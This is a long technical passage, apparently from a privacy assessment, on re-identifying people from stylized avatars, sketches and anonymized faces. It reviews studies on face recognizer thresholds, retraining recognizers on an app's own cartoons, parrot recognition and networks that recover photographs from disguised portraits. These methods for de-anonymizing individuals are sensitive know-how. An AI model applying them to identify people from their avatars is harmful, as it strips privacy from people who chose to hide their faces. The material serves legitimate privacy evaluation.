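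Dai and colleagues' tests on anime portraits support the same conclusion. Their recognizer, which also supplies the embeddings for InstantID, identified the right person in 94.9% of the InstantID portraits and 78.7% of those from three other tools, PhotoMaker, PuLID and InfiniteYou. With thresholds set on photographs at a 0.01% false positive rate, it accepted 75% of genuine pairs for InstantID and 52% for the others.

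The 94.9% is not comparable with the 8.08% for plain toonification. The gallery in the anime test had only 50 people, and Dai and colleagues represented each by an average over several photographs. The searches on CelebA-HQ had thousands of possible wrong matches.

### Why the benchmark overstates recognition

StyleBench-H leaves out every pair that its participants got wrong. At high strengths the tools sometimes produce a face that nobody would connect with the photograph, and the test excludes those pictures. The TPR of 0.76 therefore applies only to portraits that at least one person had already matched to the photograph when shown the two side by side.

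Suppose a tool draws 1,000 cartoons and people recognize 700 of them. If ArcFace matches 76% of those 700 and, say, 30% of the other 300, it matches 622 of the 1,000, or 62%. On a benchmark built only from the 700, its score would be 76%. The filter also removes strangers whom participants mistook for the subject, and those may well be among the hardest pairs for a recognizer to tell apart. Both effects make recognizers look better than they would on everything a tool produces.

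This selection suits StyleBench-H, which is meant to check whether recognizers agree with people. But it means the avatar company can't use 0.76 to estimate how many of its customers a searcher could match. For that, the company would have to run the recognizer on its own cartoons, including those that no longer look like anyone in particular.

StyleBench-H also leans toward young, white subjects, as Yun and colleagues note, so the figures may not hold for other groups.

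### The threshold problem

Yun and colleagues also used SKSF-A, a set of portrait sketches by human artists, with each person drawn in seven styles. Sketches have no skin texture and little or no colour, so they are very different from the images ArcFace was trained on. The table gives ArcFace's results on SKSF-A and on the three parts of StyleBench-H. Accuracy is the share of all pairs, same-person and different-person, that ArcFace classifies correctly at the stated threshold.

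| Test set | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.4 | Accuracy at 0.5 | TPR at 1% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleBench-H, main set | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| StyleBench-H, other styles | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| StyleBench-H, other tools | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| SKSF-A sketches | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The recognizer's AUROC on the sketches is 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. Its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 0.51, about chance, so a company that measured only accuracy at that threshold could wrongly announce that face recognition does not work on sketches.

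Both figures are correct. In a test with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, accuracy is a simple average:

accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2

A system that rejects every pair has a TPR and an FPR of 0, so its accuracy is 0.5. ArcFace is close to that at a threshold of 0.5, where its accuracy is 0.506. If almost no pairs of different people pass, that accuracy implies a TPR of about 1.2%. By the same reasoning, about 7% of genuine pairs pass at a threshold of 0.4 and 36% at 0.3.

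The threshold that lets through 1% of strangers gives a TPR of 0.62, so it must lie below 0.3. The accuracy there is (0.62 + 0.99) / 2, or about 0.80. Nothing has changed except the cut-off. The sketches lowered the scores of the right people, but those scores mostly stayed above the strangers' scores. (This calculation assumes equal numbers of the two kinds of pair on SKSF-A, which the published scores suggest.)

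The same thing happened with the two other tools in StyleBench-H. ArcFace accepted almost no genuine pairs at a threshold of 0.4, although the AUROC was 0.87. Their images retain less identifying information than the sketches, but a searcher who lowered the threshold would still match more than a third of the genuine pairs while wrongly matching one stranger in a hundred.

Yun and colleagues describe thresholds of 0.3 to 0.5 as widely used, but for ArcFace, 0.5 is very strict even on photographs. On two sets of ordinary photographs, Dai and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.20 to 0.22 was enough to hold false matches to 0.1%, and 0.25 to 0.30 to hold them to 0.01%. They used a different release of ArcFace, and thresholds do not carry over exactly between releases. For StyleID they needed 0.38 to 0.55. A report that "no cartoon scored above 0.5" therefore means little unless it also names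 the recognizer and gives the share of strangers who pass at that threshold.

Releases of the same recognizer can also differ in how well they handle sketches. The AntelopeV2 version of ArcFace had a TPR of 0.76 on SKSF-A, compared with 0.62 for the version in the table. Its accuracy at a threshold of 0.4 was only 0.56, so a test at that threshold would have missed most of its ability to recognize sketched faces.

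Finding a better threshold requires no training and little skill. The searcher stylizes photographs of some people with the same app, scores the results against photographs of other people, and picks the score that only 1% of these mismatched pairs exceed. They don't need a cartoon of the person they are looking for. The company can do the same calculation before it makes any claim about its folder.

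A search doesn't need a threshold, because it only ranks faces. Yun and colleagues used ArcFace to find the four sketches in SKSF-A closest to each photograph, and on average 73% of the results were right. When the query was a sketch instead, 51% were right. Somebody with a leaked folder of avatars might try the first kind of search, using a photograph of one person to look for her cartoon. They could then compare the four candidates by eye.

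A person may use different avatars on different sites, and a recognizer could link those stylized pictures to each other. Yun and colleagues rendered 3D avatars from 14 viewpoints and compared the views using ArcFace. The mean similarity was 0.83 between views of a realistic face and 0.44 between views of its stylized version. The average stylized pair would therefore count as a match at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5.

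### Likeness in pictures from current image assistants

General image assistants are harder to assess because their makers often replace the models and most published tests focus on realistic edits. The available scores suggest that recent models preserve much more of a face than 2025 models did.

*UnicEdit-10M* (2025) introduces a large dataset of image edits and also examines GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M, an earlier set of edits made with OpenAI's technology. Its researchers used ArcFace to compare the faces in source and edited portraits and found a similarity of 0.3025. In one example, the edit visibly changed a woman's features and face shape, and in another it changed a woman's apparent ethnicity. The researchers had an interest in finding a low score because they were presenting a competing dataset, but a score near 0.30 suggests that the edits often failed to preserve the person's likeness.

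A year later the scores were about twice as high. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 on about 300 people. They averaged the ArcFace embeddings of several photographs of each person and compared each output with that average. The mean similarity was 0.68 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.62 for Nano Banana 2 when the models edited an existing photograph, and 0.64 and 0.50 when they made a new picture from a single reference photograph.

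Ren and colleagues used the same AntelopeV2 recognizer as Dai and colleagues, whose strictest thresholds on photographs were 0.25 to 0.30. The mean scores are about twice those thresholds or more. Comparing with an average over several photographs tends to raise scores somewhat, but a typical output from either model would probably still match.

Small faces and repeated editing lowered the scores. When the face took up less than a tenth of the picture's height, the score for GPT-Image-2 was 0.56, compared with about 0.71 for larger faces, and the score for Nano Banana 2 was 0.49, compared with about 0.70. After four edits in a row, the score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 for GPT-Image-2 and from 0.65 to 0.5 for Nano Banana 2. Even then, the averages stayed well above the photographic thresholds, so a face may still be recognizable after several rounds of edits.

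These numbers come from Phota Labs, which sells a service for keeping faces consistent and so benefits if models score badly without it. The scores for the models without the service are therefore unlikely to be inflated. Phota's add-on raised GPT-Image-2's editing score from 0.68 to 0.79.

Recent models also preserved likeness well in other tests. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, scored about a million edited pictures of celebrities produced by six models, including Nano Banana. Each photograph went through four successive edits to hair, accessories or pose. Most models kept, on average, more than 70% of the original similarity score across the four edits. Several preserved young faces better than old ones.

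Ilyosbekov asked newer models to make cosmetic changes to the jaw and neck of eight synthetic faces. The median similarity between input and output was about 0.80 for both versions of GPT Image 2.6 and 0.87 for Nano Banana 2.1. These scores are high partly because each output was compared with its own input, and partly because the models were told to keep the person's identity. FLUX 3 scored 0.96, mostly because it returned near-copies of the input images.

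These results do not show how much likeness survives when a user asks an assistant for a cartoon. Neither Nair and colleagues nor Ilyosbekov tested artistic styles. Ren and colleagues tested paintings, sketches and other stylized pictures, but reported only averages over all kinds of edits. The closest evidence is the set of pictures from MTG and FLUX.2 in StyleBench-H, where ArcFace had a TPR of 0.37 at 1% FPR. That is much lower than the scores for realistic edits would suggest, but a fair part of the gap may come from using a recognizer made for photographs rather than from a loss of likeness.

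## Testing with a recognizer trained on the style

Ordinary recognizers do badly on some cartoons partly because they were trained only on photographs. A searcher can remove that disadvantage by training a recognizer on the app's own output. Running public photographs of known people through the app produces cartoons that are already labeled.

Thakral and colleagues did most of this work when they made the training pairs for ToonerGAN. The cartoon website took over ten seconds per portrait, or roughly three days for all 23,000. The same pairs could be used to train a recognizer to match each cartoon to its photograph. The dataset is public, so anyone interested in that website's style doesn't need to generate the pairs again.

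The searcher also has to know which app to use. Hanisch and colleagues expect attackers to find this out, and say attackers could also collect altered pictures from social media. A searcher who doesn't know which style or strength a customer picked can generate pictures in all of them and train on the mixture. Yet only 8 of the 49 papers Hanisch and colleagues surveyed on disguising voices, faces, gaits and other personal traits had trained a recognizer on the disguised data.

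### Parrot recognition

The idea is more than twenty years old. Newton, Sweeney and Malin (*Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, 2003) wanted to let people share surveillance video without revealing who was in it. They tried covering the eyes and nose, averaging blocks of pixels into coarse squares, and turning every pixel black or white. Face recognition software could still identify people in the altered images. The standard software of the time, Eigenfaces, described each face by how it differed from an average face along a few main directions, and returned the known face with the closest description.

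In "parrot recognition", the attacker blurs or pixelates the gallery in the same way as the disguised picture before searching it, as Gross, Sweeney and colleagues (2009) explain in a chapter of *Protecting Privacy in Video Surveillance*. A blurred face differs from a sharp photograph of the same person partly because of the blur, and blurring both pictures removes that part of the difference. Someone with the app and a set of named photographs could likewise turn the photographs into cartoons and compare cartoon with cartoon, without training anything.

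Newton and colleagues wanted a method that would work against any recognizer, including future ones. Their algorithm, k-Same, sorts faces into groups of at least k similar ones, averages each group, and publishes the average in place of every member. With k = 5, five people share one picture, so a recognizer gives the same name for all five copies and is right about at most one. Its success rate can't exceed 1/k, which is 20% here. The proof doesn't depend on how the recognizer works, so it also covers one trained on the averaged faces.

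No such proof covers the cartoonizers in this field, which redraw one face at a time without forcing two people's cartoons to be identical. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much identifying detail they leave. Even k-Same loses its guarantee if the data contains several pictures of each person, and avatar apps commonly give each customer more than one.

### Retraining ArcFace on disguised faces

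Hanisch and colleagues tested ten ways of disguising a face, none of them an artistic style. They used 8 to 20 pictures of each of 1,000 people from CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs. The recognizer was given three-quarters of each person's pictures, labeled by name, and had to identify the person in the rest. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

The test used several recognizers, including ArcFace, FaceNet and an Eigenfaces-style system, with the reference pictures disguised in the same way as the test pictures. Nine of the ten disguises kept every recognizer's accuracy below 30%. The exception was Fawkes, which makes small changes to a photograph that are meant to spoil a recognizer's training.

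They then retrained ArcFace itself. The new training pictures came from another 9,000 people and had gone through the disguise being tested, so the network could learn which features still distinguished people afterwards. On undisguised photographs, the retrained versions did about as well as the standard one. On disguised faces, most of them did much better:

| Accuracy of retrained ArcFace | Disguises |
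|---|---|
| Above 60% | Heavy blur; random removal of pixels (DP Snow); Fawkes |
| 30% to 60% | Black bar over the eyes; patterned overlay (k-RTIO); pixelation with noise (DP Pix); a synthetic replacement face (DeepPrivacy) |
| Below 30% | A synthetic replacement face (CIAGAN); random sampling of pixels (DP Samp); averaging with similar faces (k-Same-Pixel) |

The result for blur is striking because the blur mixed each pixel with its neighbours across a window 101 pixels wide, on faces only 224 pixels wide. A company that tested this blur with standard ArcFace would have seen accuracy below 30% and could have concluded that most people were safe from identification. The references were blurred the same way in both tests, so the improvement came from retraining the network.

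Hanisch and colleagues also trained on mixtures of disguised and ordinary pictures, with 25%, 50% or 75% disguised. This often worked as well as training on disguised pictures alone, and for DP Snow the 75% mixture worked better. A searcher could therefore train a recognizer on a modest number of cartoons combined with ordinary photographs.

Retraining a recognizer on altered photos can help only if they still contain identifying information. It did not help against CIAGAN, where a network trained on clear photographs did best. Hanisch and colleagues suggest that CIAGAN leaves the network little to learn from because it swaps in a different face each time. This result is a useful control because it shows that retraining doesn't automatically raise accuracy. Stylizers such as InstantID are designed to preserve the person's likeness, so a recognizer retrained on their output should have plenty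 of identifying information to use.

The table can't rank the disguises against each other, because Hanisch and colleagues deliberately chose settings at which recognizers started out doing poorly.

### Smaller groups are easier to search

Privacy tests often use large datasets from face recognition research, where including more people makes a test harder and therefore better. Hanisch and colleagues point out that including more people makes a privacy test weaker, because each person is harder to identify in a larger group and real attackers can often narrow down the candidates with other information, such as a device identifier.

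To measure the effect, they repeated the CelebA test with random groups of 500 people, then 250, and so on down to 3. Accuracy rose for every disguise. Some of the rise is due to better odds, since a random guess among three people is right a third of the time, but for most disguises accuracy rose by more than that. In small enough groups, the recognizer did as well on images protected by Fawkes as on clear photographs. Its accuracy on faces averaged with the k-Same method stayed close to chance.

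Accuracy also depends on who is in the group. When Hanisch and colleagues picked the people the recognizer identified most easily, average accuracy for groups of 15 to 500 was more than 10 percentage points above the best of ten random groups. This is a deliberate worst case, but it is relevant to the avatar company because some of its customers will have unusually distinctive faces.

### Training on stylized faces

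The evidence on artistic styles comes from two research teams, neither of which set out to break anonymity. In *Stylized-Face*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to find people's faces in generated pictures to detect violations of portrait rights. They built a dataset of 4.6 million stylized images of 62,000 people, in styles such as anime, painting and cyberpunk, and used a partly automated process to remove pictures that no longer resembled the person.

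Training on this dataset improved the true positive rate by 15.9% at a 0.01% false positive rate. For stylization methods not included in the training, the improvement was 13.3% at a 0.1% false positive rate. The abstract doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. With the 15.9% improvement, a recognizer that started at 60% would reach about 76% if the gain is in percentage points and about 70% if it is relative. Because of the cleaning step, the gains apply only to pictures that kept a likeness.

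Yun and colleagues trained the other recognizer, StyleID, on 224,000 stylized pictures of 4,073 people, 55 of each, made in ten styles with IP-Adapter, InstantID and InfiniteYou. For each tool and style, they used only the strengths at which viewers in their experiments had picked the right person out of two stylized faces about 90% of the time. They found that the likeness was noticeably worse at 70%, because viewers could often choose correctly from a broad clue such as gender.

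StyleID starts from CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP tolerates changes of style but is poor at telling people apart. Yun and colleagues left its weights unchanged and trained small corrections to them, a technique called LoRA:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x is the input to a layer, W is the layer's original weights, A reduces x to 8 numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W contains a million weights, while A and B together contain 16,000. Training changes only A and B, so it takes little compute.

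The training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = angular loss + 0.6 × contrastive loss + 0.1 × regularization loss

The angular loss is ArcFace's, with a reference direction for each person and the same added angle of 0.5:

angular loss = −log( e^(32 cos(θ + 0.5)) / ( e^(32 cos(θ + 0.5)) + Σ e^(32 cos θ′) ) )

θ is the angle to the right person's direction, and the sum covers the angles θ′ to everybody else's. Suppose a watercolour of Ines has a cosine of 0.5 with her own direction and 0.1 with Ruth's, and there is nobody else. Without the added 0.5, the loss would be almost zero and training would leave the picture where it is. With it, cos(θ + 0.5) is only 0.02 and the loss is about 2.5, so training keeps pulling the watercolour toward Ines.

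The contrastive loss compares pictures directly with each other. Each training step uses 112 pictures, two for each of 56 people:

contrastive loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) )

s⁺ is the similarity between a picture and the other picture of the same person, the sum covers its similarities s to all 111 other pictures, and τ is a constant. The two pictures of Ines will usually be in different styles, perhaps a watercolour and an anime portrait. The loss is low only if they are closer to each other than the watercolour of Ines is to a watercolour of Ruth. The network therefore has to rely on features of the person and disregard the paint.

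The regularization loss is the squared distance between the new embedding and the one that unmodified CLIP produces for the same picture. It prevents the network from changing so much that it loses CLIP's general tolerance of styles.

Yun and colleagues trained StyleID for 30,000 steps, about 15 passes through the data, on a single NVIDIA A6000 workstation graphics card. When they left out the contrastive loss, the true positive rate fell from 0.89 to 0.83 on artists' sketches but barely changed on the generated pictures.

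### How much the training helps

The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR on the three parts of StyleBench-H and on the sketches in SKSF-A. None of the people in these tests were in the training data.

| Recognizer | Main set | Other styles | Other tools | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| ArcFace, retrained on stylized faces | 0.84 | – | – | 0.63 |
| CLIP, unmodified | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
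| Peng and colleagues' method, rebuilt by Yun and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| StyleID | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

On the main set, StyleID missed 10% of genuine pairs, compared with 24% for ArcFace. The gap widens at stricter thresholds. At 0.01% FPR, StyleID missed 17% and ArcFace missed 35%.

The results for other tools are the most informative, because both the tools and the styles were new to StyleID. It matched 74% of the genuine pairs, twice as many as ArcFace, which means the pictures still contained much of the identifying information that seemed lost. A searcher may therefore not need to know which app drew a portrait, since training on a few tools can be enough to recognize people in the output of others.

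The choice of starting network made a large difference. Retraining ArcFace on the same stylized faces raised its TPR from 0.76 to 0.84 on the main set but hardly helped with sketches. SigLIP2, another network trained on pictures and captions, started far behind ArcFace but rose from 0.17 to 0.87 on the main set and from 0.16 to 0.88 on sketches. A company that tests its app by retraining only ArcFace could therefore underestimate how well a searcher can identify people. Hanisch and colleagues similarly found that, for other disguises, the best recognizer on clear photographs wasn't always the best on altered ones.

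Training on unsuitable pictures can also make a recognizer less accurate. Peng and colleagues had not released their code and data, so Yun and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and trained it on StyleID's data. It did nearly as well as StyleID on the main set but worse than ordinary ArcFace on artists' sketches. Training on Peng and colleagues' much larger dataset might have given a different result.

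StyleID also did better than ArcFace in the search for the four closest sketches in SKSF-A. With a photograph as the query, 84.7% of its results showed the right person, compared with 73.1% for ArcFace. With a sketch as the query, the rates were 70.4% and 50.5%. The gallery was small, with seven sketches of each of 134 people (938 in total), according to Yun's *SKSF-A* page on GitHub. Both recognizers did far better than chance, since a random sketch would be right about 0.7% of the time, but their rates would fall in a gallery of thousands of people.

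StyleID also seems better at linking several avatars of one person. It gave views of the same stylized 3D avatar a mean similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.44 for ArcFace. Yun and colleagues did not report StyleID's similarity scores for avatars of different people, so the 0.83 alone is not enough to judge how reliable such links would be.

StyleBench-H inflates the scores of both StyleID and ordinary recognizers, because it leaves out the pairs that people misjudged and compares each picture with its own source photograph. StyleID accepted 95% of genuine pairs on LFW, so it can match different photographs of the same person, but Yun and colleagues didn't test whether it can match a cartoon to a different photograph of the same person.

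However, StyleID is a general recognizer, and someone who wanted to search one app's avatars could train one on that app's avatars alone. They could also start from StyleID, which Yun and colleagues have published with a few lines of code for loading it. Yun's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also lists the training pictures. Smaller versions of StyleID need about a quarter or a twentieth of the computation, and even the smallest did better than ArcFace on every measure in these tests.

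The avatar company could run the more demanding test itself. It would collect several public photographs of each person, put them through its own app in every style and strength, then train a recognizer on some of the people and test it on the rest. The test would compare each cartoon with a photograph other than its source. The company should try at least two starting networks and report results for each style separately, because people may be much easier to identify in one style than in another.

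### Sketches and caricatures

Police were searching mugshot collections with sketches drawn from witnesses' descriptions before avatar apps existed, and researchers have trained recognizers for this task and for caricatures. Forensic sketches are in one way harder to match than cartoons from an app, because the artist has never seen the suspect and the sketch includes the witness's mistakes as well as the artist's style. An app works directly from the photograph and changes it in roughly the same way for each customer, so a recognizer trained on the app's style can learn those changes.

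A good caricature exaggerates the features that set a person apart, so a recognizer trained on caricatures could match a very distorted drawing more easily than a faithful but bland one.

### Cartoons made to defeat recognizers

The stylizers tested so far were designed either to preserve a likeness or without regard to it. ToonerGAN is designed to remove the likeness that software can measure, and its defenders could argue that training a recognizer on the style does not help when a picture has been optimized to be misread. The closest test of this argument uses edited photographs.

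In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained recognizers to resist edits designed to fool them. Their editing method, BoundStyle, finds the code from which the face generator StyleGAN3 reproduces a photograph, then changes that code step by step in the direction that most reduces the similarity to another photograph of the person. A limit on the size of the change keeps the face recognizable to people. The edits look like slight ageing or a change of pose or lighting. BoundStyle has the same aim as ToonerGAN's reversed identity loss but works on one picture at a time.

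The edits made ordinary recognizers much worse at matching faces. Before the edits, ArcFace accepted 99.5% of the genuine pairs from LFW, at a threshold that also accepted 1% of pairs of different people. After the edits, it accepted 74.1% of the genuine pairs at a moderate limit and 45.0% at the highest. Edits designed against one recognizer also fooled others to a large extent, which is consistent with Thakral and colleagues' finding that cartoons optimized against AdaFace also fooled two other recognizers.

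Shapira and colleagues then retrained two recognizers on about 52,000 pairs of photographs, editing pictures during training. To save time, they used a weak version of BoundStyle with 3 steps instead of 30. Training took four days on eight graphics cards. The recognizers kept their accuracy on unedited photographs and recovered part of it on edited ones. For one recognizer, RepVGG, the share of genuine LFW pairs accepted rose from 69.4% to 84.7% at a moderate limit and from 40.5% to 54.3% at the highest.

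The training also helped against DiffPrivate, an editing method it had not included, but it helped less when the pictures were optimized against the retrained recognizer. At DiffPrivate's strongest setting, RepVGG accepted 38.0% of genuine pairs before the training. After the training, RepVGG accepted 88.9% if the pictures had been optimized against its old version and 50.0% if they had been optimized against the retrained one.

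The maker of an already public avatar could optimize it only against recognizers that existed at the time, while a searcher can train a new one years later. The avatar company could redraw the cartoons in its own folder, but it can't change copies that have leaked. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point, noting that their retrained models still recognize faces that people have protected with such edits. However, retraining only partly restored recognition, and on a second set of photographs, VGG-Face, it hardly helped against the strongest edits made with knowledge of the new recognizer. People also found faces edited at those settings much harder to match, so some of the identity had probably gone.

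These were realistic photographs with modest changes, and a cartoon loses far more detail, so StyleAT doesn't settle whether an adapted recognizer could identify people in ToonerGAN's images. Thakral and colleagues did not test this, and neither Yun and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues included ToonerGAN in their tests. ToonerGAN's Recall@1 of 0.015% is therefore evidence only about ordinary recognizers.

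Anyone with a copy of ToonerGAN could easily run the missing test, which is to train a recognizer on its cartoons. The model draws a picture in about 69 milliseconds on one high-end graphics card, so generating a training set as large as StyleID's would take a little over four hours. I expect the trained recognizer would do better than chance. People matched the cartoons to photographs 92% of the time, though partly from backgrounds, and retraining ArcFace defeated Fawkes, which also works by misleading recognizers. But ToonerGAN's StyleGAN2 generator redraws the whole face and may remove individual detail that no training can recover.

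## Trying to recover the original photo

A searcher who has the app can use its pairs of photographs and cartoons to train a network that turns a cartoon back into a photograph, then give the result to an ordinary recognizer. This avoids retraining the recognizer. The recovered picture can't contain more information about the person than the cartoon did, since the network has only the cartoon and what it has learned about faces in general. But it can put that information into a form that a recognizer trained on photographs can use.

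### Inversion and reconstruction

*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024) distinguishes two processes that a recovery network can combine. Inversion undoes the transformation, and it can return the exact original if the transformation discarded nothing, as when software shuffles the blocks of a face in a fixed order. Reconstruction fills gaps using regularities in faces. For example, both eyes are usually the same colour. A reconstructed photo always differs somewhat from the original.

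A caricature can sometimes be reversed. If the tool doubles each person's difference from an average nose width of 30 pixels, a nose drawn 42 pixels wide must have been 36 pixels wide in the photograph, because 30 + (42 − 30) / 2 = 36. If the tool instead draws every nose 20 pixels wide, the drawing contains no information about the original width, and a network can only guess a width that is common among otherwise similar faces.

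AdaIN, the style transfer formula that replaces the mean and standard deviation of each filter's responses, falls in between. Its output preserves this pattern:

(x − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Anyone who knows the artwork's mean and standard deviation can extract the pattern of where the filter responded strongly or weakly. The photograph's own μ(x) and σ(x), which carry much of its colour and texture, are missing from the output, so a network has to estimate them.

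Most cartoons can't be fully converted back into the original photo. If toonification's latent code left out a mole, a recovery network could restore it only by luck. Diffusion stylizers also start from random noise, so they can turn one selfie into many portraits.

But identifying someone doesn't require the exact photograph. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on generating faces from stored embeddings, argues that the original can't be determined because many photographs fit the same embedding, but that any picture showing the same person still reveals who they are.

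### Recovering faces from stylized portraits

In *Identity-preserving Face Recovery from Stylized Portraits*, Shiri, Yu and colleagues (2019) tested recovery directly on artistic styles. They used a fast form of neural style transfer to redraw 110,000 CelebA photographs in three styles, called Scream, Candy and Mosaic. They trained on the resulting pairs of portraits and photographs, at 128 by 128 pixels. For testing, they redrew 2,000 other photographs in ten styles, seven of which were not used in training.

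Their style removal network compresses a portrait into a set of features and expands these into a photograph, straightening tilted faces along the way. During training, a discriminator compares the results with real photographs. The loss has three parts:

total loss = pixel loss + 0.01 × realism loss + 0.001 × identity loss

The pixel loss is the squared difference between the recovered and real photographs. The realism loss falls when the discriminator classifies the output as a real photograph. The identity loss is the squared distance between the features that the recognizer FaceNet computes for the two pictures. With the pixel loss alone, the faces came out blurred. Adding the realism loss made them sharper, but the network sometimes added false wrinkles, produced the wrong hair colour or changed the person's apparent gender. The identity loss reduced these errors.

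Shiri and colleagues then used a different recognizer to search for 1,000 recovered faces among 1,000 real photographs. The right photograph was among the five closest for 90.9% of faces in the trained styles, 84.9% in the other styles and 89.1% for hand-drawn sketches. Random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. Recovering each face took 8 milliseconds.

These figures overstate what a searcher could do with a stolen folder of avatars, because the gallery contained the photographs the portraits were made from. The comparison also has no result for the same recognizer on the portraits before recovery. Some of the 90.9% may have been achievable without recovery, since neural style transfer keeps the layout of the face.

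The backgrounds give some evidence that the network learned to partly undo the styles it was trained on. For those styles, it restored the background's colour and texture, which it could not have inferred from what it had learned about faces. For two styles absent from the training, it produced backgrounds that didn't match, so it apparently relied more on guesswork there.

Training such a network doesn't require many styles. Increasing the number of training styles from one to three raised the structural similarity between recovered and real photographs from 0.54 to 0.68 on untrained styles, where 1 means identical pictures, but using five raised it only to 0.69. *Identity-preserving Face Recovery from Portraits* (Shiri, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier version of the system, which used 10,000 training photographs and an identity loss based on a network for recognizing objects.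 It succeeded in 74.5% of searches on untrained styles, about ten percentage points less than the later version. The two versions differ in several ways, so the later version's gain can't be credited to the face recognizer alone.

Recovery can also link portraits to each other without a photograph. Shiri and colleagues took faces recovered from one style and searched for the same people among faces recovered from other styles. The right person was among the five closest matches 92% of the time. However, each person's portraits in the test came from the same photograph, and a person's avatars on two sites might not.

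### Fifteen ways of hiding a face

Todt and colleagues asked more generally which transformations a network can reverse. They trained a recovery network on CelebA photographs of 4,500 people and altered copies of them, then tested it on 300 other people. The gallery held different, unaltered photographs of those 300, which is closer to a real search than the test on stylized portraits.

The recovery network is deliberately simple. It compresses the picture, passes it through one layer that connects every position to every other, and expands it again. That layer lets it move information across the whole picture. Pix2Pix, a general network for turning one kind of image into another, has no such layer and failed to undo block shuffling, while the new network almost fully reversed it.

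Of the 15 methods, 11 were at least partly reversible:

| What the method does | Methods | Result after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles blocks or pixels | Block Permutation, Pixel Relocation | Almost as recognizable as the original photographs |
| Obscures all or part of the face | Blur, pixelation, noise, an eye bar, Fawkes, k-RTIO, DP Pix, DP Snow, DP Samp | From very little improvement (DP Samp) to almost complete recovery (DP Snow) |
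| Replaces the face or averages it with others | DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN, k-Same-Pixel, k-Same-Eigen | No more than 15% of people identified |

The 15% figure is an upper limit across several recognizers. A random guess among 300 people would be right only 0.3% of the time, though, so even a result well below 15% could mean that some identifying information remains.

Recovery depended on training with the right transformation. Networks recovered blurred faces best when they had trained on the same strength of blur, and did worse as the training pictures became less similar to the test pictures. Shiri and colleagues' network lost only about six percentage points on styles it had not trained on, but nearly all of its test portraits came from a single style-transfer method. A network trained on one company's watercolours may therefore work on that company's sketches but fail on another company's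 cartoons.

The choice of training faces mattered less. Todt and colleagues also trained their network on DigiFace-1M, a set of computer-generated faces, and it still worked well on photographs of real people for most methods. A searcher could therefore build the training set without photographs of real people.

In a separate test, 98 people judged whether an altered picture and an ordinary photograph showed the same person. Recognizers given the recovered version of the altered picture generally scored slightly higher than the people did.

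None of the 15 methods was an artistic style, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of cartoon filters a network could reverse. They show that a picture can look unrecognizable, or defeat an ordinary recognizer, and still contain enough information to identify the person. They also suggest that recovery is more likely to work when a transformation obscures identifying details than if it removes them. A stylizer designed to preserve a likeness leaves many of those details in place.

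The reassuring 15% does not apply to cartoons, even though a cartoonizer also redraws the whole face. DeepPrivacy deletes the face and draws a new one from its surroundings and a few points marking the pose, while a cartoonizer works from the face itself.

### Recovery with newer networks

A recent test shows how much this difference can matter. In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) attacked five tools that alter a face's identity while keeping its expression and pose. For each tool, they trained a separate recovery network on pairs of original and altered pictures, without using knowledge of how the tool worked. They combined a pixel loss with an identity loss, as Shiri and colleagues did, and added a loss for general visual resemblance.

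The tools had hidden most faces from ordinary recognizers. After recovery, the average match rate across five recognizers was 94% to 100%, depending on the tool, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 72% to 97% at a rate of 0.001%. The searches ran over frames from a fixed set of videos, so a match could be another frame from the same video, which is easier to find than a photograph from a different day.

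The faces recovered by one tool, FIVA, resembled the people less than those from the other tools, but most recognizers still matched them. The match rate again depended on the recognizer. At the strictest setting, AdaFace matched 94% of FIVA's recovered faces and FaceNet matched only 4%.

Rosberg and colleagues also tried to recover the original faces from images altered by their own tool. After recovery, 97% of the faces matched the originals at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The match rate fell to 8% when they added a little random noise to each altered face and used a diffusion model to clean it up before attempting recovery. The recovery network had probably relied on traces too faint to see, which the noise destroyed. Noise is unlikely to protect a cartoon as well if the drawing itself shows a clear likeness.

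*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes a tool designed to disguise a face and later restore it. ArcFace accepted 99.1% of same-person pairs from the original photographs and 0.56% after the disguise, yet the restored faces were accurate enough to identify people again. A match rate near zero therefore doesn't rule out recovering the person with the right software. The result doesn't show that a cartoon app's pictures are reversible, because the app has no built-in way to restore the original.

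These studies all altered realistic photographs. A diffusion model trained on an app's own pairs of photos and cartoons would probably turn cartoons into much more realistic photographs than the 2019 network did, but the results wouldn't necessarily be closer to the original photos.

### A convincing face may belong to nobody

A generator can produce a sharp, plausible photograph from almost any input, even one that retains very little of the person. *InstaRevive* (2025), a paper on repairing damaged images, shows several outputs generated from the same input. The shape of a hat varies between them, and the identity of the face varies slightly, but every version is consistent with the damaged picture. If a cartoon is also consistent with many faces, a searcher who generates one photograph from it gets only one of those faces and can't tell from the photograph's quality whether it is the right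 one.

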